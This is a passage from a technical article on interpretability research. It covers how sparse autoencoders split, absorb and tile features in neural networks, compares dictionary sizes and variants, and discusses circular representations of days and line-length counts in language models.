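H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives ψ, and Bereska and colleagues count ψ > 1 as superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons. Its values, computed only from activations, had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed from the networks' weights. They then applied it to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As they reduced the number of dimensions, ψ rose to about 1 and no higher. With still fewer dimensions, the networks began to fail at the task. They think this is because such tasks use the same features on almost every input. This fits the toy model, in which dense features do not share dimensions.

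Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. If dropout also makes neurons more polysemantic, as earlier work had found, then polysemanticity can increase while superposition decreases. In the small language model Pythia-70M, an early layer showed heavy superposition by this measure. The paper reports two different counts of effective features for that layer, 5,600 and 10,000, and the larger is about 20 per neuron.

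Bereska and colleagues also used the measure to test a prediction from the toy model, with mixed results. In that model, superposition made networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. This suggests that training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, such training could double the number of effective features when there were two classes and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. The number tended to rise in wider networks and fall in narrow ones.

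These numbers depend on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks rather than trusting absolute counts. A more basic problem is that F gives rare features little weight. In their example, a network might use 1,000 interpretable features but have an F of only 50, because most of them rarely fire. If that network had 100 neurons, ψ would be 0.5, indicating no superposition, even though the network used ten times as many features as it had neurons. The measure can therefore miss superposition among rare features, where, according to the theory, superposition is most likely.

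### Does superposition make disentangling hard?

Elhage and colleagues conjecture that superposition makes generative models hard to disentangle, and they support this partly with an argument about variational autoencoders, whose prior is a normal distribution for each latent. A sparse feature is zero on most inputs, so its distribution is far from normal, but the distribution of a sum of many sparse features is much closer to normal. The prior may therefore push the model to mix sparse features together.

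The conjecture doesn't explain the difficulties on dSprites, where there are ten latents for five factors. The main obstacle there was that rotating the code didn't change the idealized objective. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give another reason to doubt the conjecture for dense factors. They analyzed how a simplified network divides its dimensions among features and found that sharing a dimension can help only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when most of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. It is 1.8 for an evenly spread variable, such as a shape's position, and about 5,000 for a feature that is on for 0.02% of tokens and off otherwise.

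The conjecture is more plausible for photographs or text, which contain many rare features. But a model may still drop rare features instead of superposing them, as a β-VAE probably would. Superposition works only if the decoder can filter out small amounts of interference, and noise in the latents makes this harder. The conjecture therefore seems more likely to hold for generative models with wide, low-noise codes.

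Features can also merge. When two features in the toy model always occurred together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum and discarded their difference, so no later analysis of the code could separate them. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training a generative model on pictures drawn from hundreds of known, rare factors, then checking whether a sparse decoder can recover more factors from the latents than there are latents.

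## Sparse autoencoders: many features, cut more or less finely

Before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the overlapping directions in a layer, researchers must choose how many directions it will learn. The features it learns depend heavily on this choice.

### From activation vector to sparse code and back

Let x be an activation vector. For each latent i, the encoder computes a strength

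fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned bias. The toy model read its features back in the same way. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the latents' directions:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts both halves to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active latents, weighted by λ. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Bricken and colleagues had solved the same problem by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

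This formula has no term for concepts or for what the network later does with x. Researchers hope that a sparse code will also be interpretable, but they have to check afterwards. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, so they combined the reconstruction error with counts of how often latents fired, tests on toy models and a lot of manual inspection.

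"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly because it is a weak method. Classical dictionary learning searches for the best code for each input separately, and might recover features that the network itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one layer of the network, so the network can probably use whatever features the encoder finds.

The L1 penalty makes latents too weak. Suppose a single latent, with a direction of length 1, should have strength a. If its actual strength is f, the error plus the penalty is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants that avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input over a batch,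 so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and passes any strength above it unchanged, while a penalty on the number of active latents keeps the code sparse. In every variant, the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and how sparse the code should be.

| | β-VAE on dSprites | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it rebuilds | Pictures | Another network's activation vectors |
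| Number of latents | 10 | 512 to about 34 million |
| Active on one input | Every latent that carries a factor | Usually tens to hundreds |
| What limits the code | Noise in each latent | A penalty or cap on activity |
| When names arrive | Before training, from the drawing program | After training, from the inputs that activate a latent |
| What counts as success | Each latent follows one known factor | Accurate reconstruction from a few latents that people can interpret |

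### The founding studies

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. They measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction a dictionary kept by replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and testing how well the language model still predicted text. The 4,096-latent dictionary kept 79%, and one with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into such percentages, because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last.

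Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Besides the dictionary of 34 million latents, they trained two smaller ones, of about 1 and 4 million. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents, which never fired in the team's sample, rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. A latent that never fires gets no signal to improve, so Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset such latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

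Neither study found a size at which the features ran out. In the range that Templeton and colleagues tested, the loss fell as a power of the computing budget, and the best number of latents rose with the budget. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, but larger dictionaries also changed features that smaller ones had already found. If the network had a fixed stock of features and the SAEs were finding them in order from the most common to the rarest, we would expect the first result but not the second.

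### One base64 feature, then three, then many

In the 512-latent dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They found three in the 4,096-latent dictionary and many more in a dictionary of 16,384, and called this feature splitting. One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on strings that decoded to ordinary text, though the team saw no pattern in them at first.

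In splitting letters from digits, the larger dictionary had picked up a distinction that the network used for prediction. The language model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, joins neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a token made of digits can't start with another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent made further digits much less likely than the letter latent did.

Other features split by topic. The smallest dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "remainder". The 16,384-latent dictionary had a version of this latent specific to machine learning, which did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Features sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement did not form a neat tree.

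Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, because features that lead to similar predictions would have similar directions. A small dictionary would summarize the full set by covering each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, the choice of dictionary size doesn't matter much.

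When a wider dictionary splits a feature, it may be revealing finer structure in the network, but Shi and colleagues point out that it may also be lowering the training loss without finding any more of the network's features. The model's predictions independently support the base64 split, but most splits have not been checked in this way.

### A latent with a hole in it

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Combining the two gives a single "starts with L" detector. The researchers also identified a more troublesome outcome, which they called feature absorption.

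They used first letters because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared it with latents from published SAEs. One dictionary had a latent, number 6510, that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many true cases it catches, was 0.81. But it did not fire on the token "short". Another latent, number 1085, did, and its other activations were on variants of the same word, such as "SHORT".

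Latent 1085 had taken over part of the main latent's function. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction to the activation vector. Zeroing latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

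A toy model shows where the holes come from. It has four features with perpendicular directions of length 1, and every active feature has strength 1. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

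The absorbing code has a lower sparsity penalty. When both features are present, separate latents need a total strength of 2, while one latent pointing along the sum needs only √2, or about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly. Averaged over all inputs, the penalty for these two features falls from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ. The absorbing code also has a lower penalty if we count active latents instead of adding up strengths, with an average of 0.25 active latents instead of 0.30.

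Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setup like this one. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only one family of solutions, with perpendicular directions and equal strengths, so it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. In experiments, Chanin's team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma and their own for two other language models. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are probably underestimates, since the measure counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

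First-letter latents in the sparsest dictionaries tended to be right when they fired, but they missed many words. The least sparse dictionaries tended to catch more of those words, at the expense of more wrong firings. None of the latents did as well as the linear probes.

Latent 6510 is close to monosemantic by the definition used here, because nearly every token that activates it starts with S. But when it doesn't activate, that is only weak evidence that the token doesn't start with S. This matters most for someone who wants to use a latent to detect something, such as deceptive text, because the examples that activate it would look convincing and wouldn't reveal the cases it misses.

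*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". Latent 6510 then means something like "starts with S, but isn't one of the words that have their own latent". Under this description, the latents are mutually exclusive categories instead of a hierarchy, and such categories are a more stable solution for an SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption by the sets of inputs the latents cover. After a split, several narrow latents together cover the broad latent's inputs with little overlap, whereas after absorption the broad latent remains but misses part of a narrower concept.

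The penalty on active latents also affects how finely a dictionary divides a family of concepts. Suppose that k members of a family are active at once and each differs from the family's shared direction by an amount α. Using one shared latent instead of k separate ones reduces the penalty by (k − 1)λ but leaves a squared error of kα². The shared latent therefore gives a lower total loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1), a threshold given in *HiPACE* (2026). For three members with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The paper also calls this outcome absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

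### Blue squares and Einstein

Leask and colleagues directly tested whether a true list of features exists. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Differences between training runs are evidence about uniqueness, and the team focused on completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure called stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it must carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something already there and works better as a replacement. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller SAE. The usual cutoff for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, was a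 cosine similarity of 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was also noticeably worse at reconstructing the inputs on which this latent fired. So the smaller SAE missed some features altogether and described others too coarsely. Reconstruction error continued to fall at every size up to 98,304 latents.

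Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which splitting would not lead us to expect. Leask and colleagues explain this with pictures of three shapes in three colors. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each shape and one for each color, and use two of them per picture. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one per picture, which sparsity favors. This solution becomes available only as dictionaries grow, since 100 colors and 100 shapes would take 200 separate latents but 10,000 combined ones.

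The nine-latent dictionary is a local code like the one in Thorpe's example, monosemantic but not disentangled. The six-latent dictionary is a factored code, which is monosemantic and, at least in the looser sense, disentangled. Researchers use sparsity pressure to get monosemantic latents, but here it works directly against disentanglement.

The team looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared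 with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

These results show that many directions have interpretable parts, but it is less certain that the latents themselves are composite. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of what distinguishes "Einstein" may not come from the listed parts. By the reasoning of Bricken and colleagues, the directions could also share parts even if the network treats Einstein as a single feature. Einstein's direction should still resemble those of other scientists, because all of them call for similar predictions.

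Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommended that researchers try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments covered two language models and used smaller dictionaries than those for Claude.

### Nested dictionaries

If every size has something to offer, one SAE could perhaps contain several. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a method named after Russian nesting dolls. They order the latents and pick a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full dictionary. Writing x̂ₘ for the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, they minimize

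‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + …

so that the first m₁ latents have to do a decent job on their own.

Matryoshka SAEs remove much of the incentive for absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, "Lily" got its own latent and the general one stopped firing on it. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from its first m₁ latents alone. If the general latent is among them and the "Lily" latent is not, that reconstruction gets worse when the general latent doesn't fire on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent still fired on both names.

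The team then trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with nested parts, the smallest containing 2,048 latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. One latent per first letter was enough, compared with three for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. But it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

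A language model's explanations of the latents scored about as well for the Matryoshka SAE as for BatchTopK, despite the tenfold difference in absorption. Apparently, a latent can be just as easy to describe when it fails to fire in some cases where it should.

Bussmann and colleagues take their results as evidence that absorption comes from the training objective and is not a fundamental limit. This seems right for first letters. But someone still has to choose the nested sizes, and that choice influences which concepts count as general. Some variation between dictionaries also remains, since nested training does not guarantee that the same useful features return in another run or at another level of sparsity, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Others have tried to learn the hierarchy itself, as in *Tree SAE* (2026).

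### The case for a fixed list

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) revived the idea that SAEs of different sizes all sample one underlying list of features. The theory starts by postulating that a model's representation of any input is a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list of M, with nonnegative weights, at most K of which are above zero for any one input. The directions must also differ enough that no two such sets of weights produce the same vector, with some margin to spare. The pentagon of five features fails this condition for K = 2, since A and C together produce the same vector as B alone.

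From this they prove that if every combination of K features occurs and the strengths vary freely, the list is unique in a fairly strong sense. No dictionary of any size can then describe all the inputs exactly with fewer than K active latents, and one with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K for some inputs. A dictionary with the same M and K must be the same list, possibly in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the features on this list atomic.

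Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list, and their reconstructions are inexact. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. If a dictionary with m latents, of which at most K can be active at once, has close to the lowest error possible for its size, it must contain a good match for every atomic feature that is common enough. A feature is common enough if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m most common. As dictionaries grow, they should therefore keep the common features they already have and add rarer ones.

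The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers on the order of √m features, or about 64 in a dictionary of 4,096 if we ignore the constant. In simulations, the SAEs recovered a much larger share. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the theorems in their final form and checked the results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

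They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which convert a whole text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors. They increased the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents by repeatedly doubling it, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew.

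If the theory is right, many features in a small SAE should have counterparts in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the NVIDIA model had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist. The shares of directions with matches were lower at other sizes (59% and 51% at 512 latents, 48% and 39% at 32,768).

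SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features common to both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15% of PCA directions, for which the median was 1%. SAE directions therefore seem to depend less on the particular data than PCA directions do.

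### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for hierarchies, in which a large enough dictionary should contain latents for both parent and child features. The most surprising implication is that if a parent feature disappears through splitting, it should come back as the dictionary grows further.

They explain this with three concepts, pet, dog and cat, where every pet in the data is either a dog or a cat. An SAE with one latent will use a direction close to "pet", which fires for both animals. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires for pets in general. With three, each concept can have its own latent. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. Too tight a cap on active latents can also cause the SAE to lose the general "pet" latent, because "pet plus dog" needs only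 one active latent, while separate "pet" and "dog" latents need two.

A test set of single words showed this pattern. At 512 latents, the SAE for the Google model had a latent for words starting with "a" that fired on 88% of words starting with "ap". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent fired on only 34% of "ap" words, and the SAE had a separate latent for "ap". At 131,072 latents, a general latent fired on 93% of "ap" words, and the SAE still had a separate latent for "ap". Across word beginnings, places and species, the average F1 score at every level of the hierarchy was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

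When the team allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the same number as the largest, the dip and recovery disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. Their main experiment increased dictionary size and the number of active latents together, so if they are right, the parents returned more because of the sparsity setting than because of dictionary size.

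### What the tests settle

In the tests on these two embedding models, many coarse features survived a large increase in dictionary size, alongside more specific ones, rather than simply being replaced by them. In the largest dictionary for the Google model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one was usually active whenever the other was. Some pairs formed chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. An ordinary SAE can therefore hold several levels of detail without a nested loss.

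Some of the apparent conflict with Leask and colleagues also disappears. Both teams found that larger dictionaries repeat many features from smaller ones and add new features, and a small dictionary that contains only the most common features is bound to be incomplete.

Whether atomic features exist remains open, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory implies persistence, but properties that are common and strongly marked in text might persist in any reasonable sparse code, even without a fixed list of atomic features. About 30% of the directions at 4,096 latents and more than half of those at 32,768 did not persist. The team also had no true list to compare with, so they used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atomic features when they broke a smaller SAE's latents into parts.

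The theorems also assume away the cases that caused the most trouble. In the example with shapes and colors, two colors never occur in one picture, and blue and square always have the same strength. The uniqueness theorem requires that every combination of features occur and that their strengths vary freely, so it doesn't rule out the nine-latent code. Similarly, the hierarchical theorem lets a child feature be stronger than its parent, and absorbing the parent exactly would then require a negative strength, which an SAE can't produce. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the strengths are always equal, so the parent's latent can drop to exactly zero. Which assumption better describes real networks has to be tested empirically.

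Dictionary size matters less if larger dictionaries mostly extend smaller ones, but this theoretical result depends on allowing about the right number of active latents, and nobody knows K for a real model. With 128 active latents instead of 32, the persistent share at 4,096 latents fell to 59% for the Google model and 64% for the NVIDIA one. Those shares are still substantial, but which features persist evidently depends on how many latents can be active.

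The clearest remaining disagreement is about very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues expect more combinations as size increases, while Peng and colleagues expect combinations to separate into their parts. The GPT-2 dictionaries behind the Einstein example can't be used to settle this, because they grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, and Peng and colleagues would expect molecules under those conditions too. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, the typical cosine between latents for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, which is consistent with a shared part having separated out. But that result covers one small family of features in one embedding model, and they have not yet tested the theory on the residual streams of language models, where most of the evidence for absorption and combination comes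 from. Training a meta-SAE on a large residual-stream dictionary with enough active latents would be a fairly direct test.

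## Continuous quantities that become many features

Whether a word starts with S is a yes-or-no property, but the rotation of a shape in a dSprites image is continuous. Disentanglement researchers treat rotation as one factor, though the β-VAE used two latents to represent it. An SAE tends to spread a continuous quantity over many latents, each active over a small range of values.

### Twelve latents around a circle

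Suppose a network represents a rotation angle θ as the activation vector (cos θ, sin θ), a point on the unit circle. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the strongest latent for each input. If it has twelve latents with directions 30° apart, each is active for angles within 15° of its own direction. For an input at angle φ from the active latent's direction, the best latent strength is cos φ, and the reconstruction misses the true point by sin φ, which is at most 0.26. The twelve latents together explain 97.7% of the variance.

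Each latent is monosemantic, since a person can describe it with a phrase like "rotated by 15 to 45 degrees". The code is also disentangled in the looser sense, because each latent responds only to rotation, but not in the stricter sense, because twelve latents represent that one factor.

The code also loses much of what made rotation a single variable. Turning the shape from 40° to 50° switches one latent off and another on. Turning it from 20° to 40° leaves the code unchanged, because both angles are 10° from the same latent's direction. A list of active latents doesn't show which ones are neighbors. Their directions do, since the cosine is 0.87 between neighbors and −1 between opposites. Steering with a single latent works badly, because raising its strength mostly lengthens the vector instead of rotating it.

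Four latents, one for each end of the two axes, could rebuild every point exactly. Two of them would usually have to be active for each input, so a penalty on the number of active latents favors the twelve. An L1 penalty also favors more latents. With n evenly spaced directions and two neighbors active at a time, an ideal encoder can rebuild every point exactly with an average total strength of tan(π/n)/(π/n), which falls as n grows.

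| Latents | Spacing | Average total strength, exact reconstruction | Largest error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 30° | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved more general versions of both effects. If a feature fills out d dimensions and at most k < d latents are active for it, then reconstructing it to within ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) directions. For a circle and k = 1, halving the error doubles the number of latents needed. They also showed that, if the L1 penalty is not too large, adding another direction within the feature's subspace lowers the loss even when the existing directions already span it. The second result assumes ideal strengths and does not cover TopK.

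In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that, as latents were added, the loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens. In this literature, "manifold" usually means a curve or curved surface of activation vectors. They worried that an SAE might use up its latents on a few common curves instead of learning rare features. In a simulation where one feature was such a curve and the rest were discrete, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

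Real networks may not have this problem. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the distance from the center, between 0.5 and 2, adding latents beyond about two per dimension (four for a circle) stopped improving the SAEs. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires when the vector's component along some direction exceeds a threshold, so the arc it covers depends on the radius. A threshold of 0.966 picks out a 30° arc at radius 1, but a 122° arc at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. The team also looked for near-duplicate directions, which very fine tiling would produce. They found few in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and more in an SAE for an image model, where simple duplication could explain them.

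### Regions that an encoder can isolate

The trouble with thresholds is one case of a more general limit. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an SAE's encoder as two steps. The first computes a list of numbers v, one per latent, from weighted sums of the activation vector. The second replaces v with the nearest point in an allowed set S:

g(v) = the π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖².

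For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, S contains only those of these lists with at most k numbers above zero. JumpReLU combines two such steps. The encoder determines each latent's receptive field, which is the region of activation space where the latent fires. A latent can be monosemantic only if this region matches the region a concept occupies.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from all the others. A TopK latent fires only if its activation is among the k largest, which suits concepts that differ in angle. Using a fixed k also assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

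Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Flat boundaries could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those closer in. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas the other SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

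The team then designed an SAE called SpaDE for data like this. Its encoder measures the distance from the activation vector to a learned point for each latent, and its set S contains the non-negative lists that sum to 1. SpaDE had F1 scores of 1 on both the inner and outer clusters, and it had the most monosemantic latents on the activations of an image model. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of matching an SAE to its data, not as the best SAE for every purpose. They liken their argument to Locatello and colleagues' theorem about disentangling.

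These experiments used mutually exclusive categories. SpaDE would probably tile a continuous quantity as well, since its latents are designed to fire near one point and so each covers a patch of the curve.

### Circles for days and months

Language models contain features that need more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature might only be two simpler features side by side, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined a test for this. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no choice of axes puts a large share of the points at zero on one of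 them. Real data fit either description only approximately, so the team measured degrees of reducibility.

To find such features, they grouped SAE latents whose directions had high cosine similarity, then rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open language model, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th for irreducibility, the group for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the group for months ranked 28th.

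The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems. For each layer, the team fitted a plane in which the activations for the named day lie on a circle. They moved the point to another day's angle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. So most of the information these models use about the day in this task is in its position on the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for arithmetic.

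Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and were unsure why. They also saw that "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

Later work casts doubt on that suggestion. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between adjacent days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation toward the center of the circle, usually along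 the line for one of the two days, so it didn't fill the gaps either.

The day of the week therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, one latent per day would miss no intermediate values, but it would still leave out the circular arrangement that the models use for arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues did not test truly continuous quantities.

### Counting the characters in a line

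The number of characters in a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. Many documents have a maximum line width, and a language model has to predict where the line breaks fall, even though its input tokens don't come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

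When the team averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single "count" direction. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear readout still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985.

The dictionary, a relative of the SAE with 10 million latents, had ten latents for this quantity. One fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. Two or three latents were active at a time. Together, the ten closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Ten latents in six dimensions is close to the two per dimension at which Michaud and colleagues' toy SAEs levelled off, although here each latent covers a stretch of the curve instead of one end of an axis.

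The team confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt where the next word was too long to fit, replacing the count within these dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The curved shape matters for the computation. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, and certain attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest just before the line is full. The cosine between matching points is at most about 0.25 in the model's ordinary activations, but close to 1 after one head's transformation. A single direction would not allow this rotation, because a linear operation can only stretch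 or shift a one-dimensional count.

### Changing the unit, or regrouping the latents

The rotating curves are probably the best evidence that one direction per concept is the wrong goal for some quantities. Bengio and colleagues had already expected some factors to need a group of numbers. On this view, researchers should look for subspaces or curves. A latent for "35 to 55 characters" would be an artifact of the tool, even if it is perfectly monosemantic.

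However, the latents may be good enough if researchers can regroup them afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten latents and the curve to be equivalent descriptions, apart from reconstruction error. They think that stopping at the latents makes the explanation needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". But they found the curve through the latents, after an earlier attempt with supervised probes had gone poorly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They could also check every latent against the true value, because a program can count characters. For most concepts, researchers would need a method that finds the groups without knowing the quantity.

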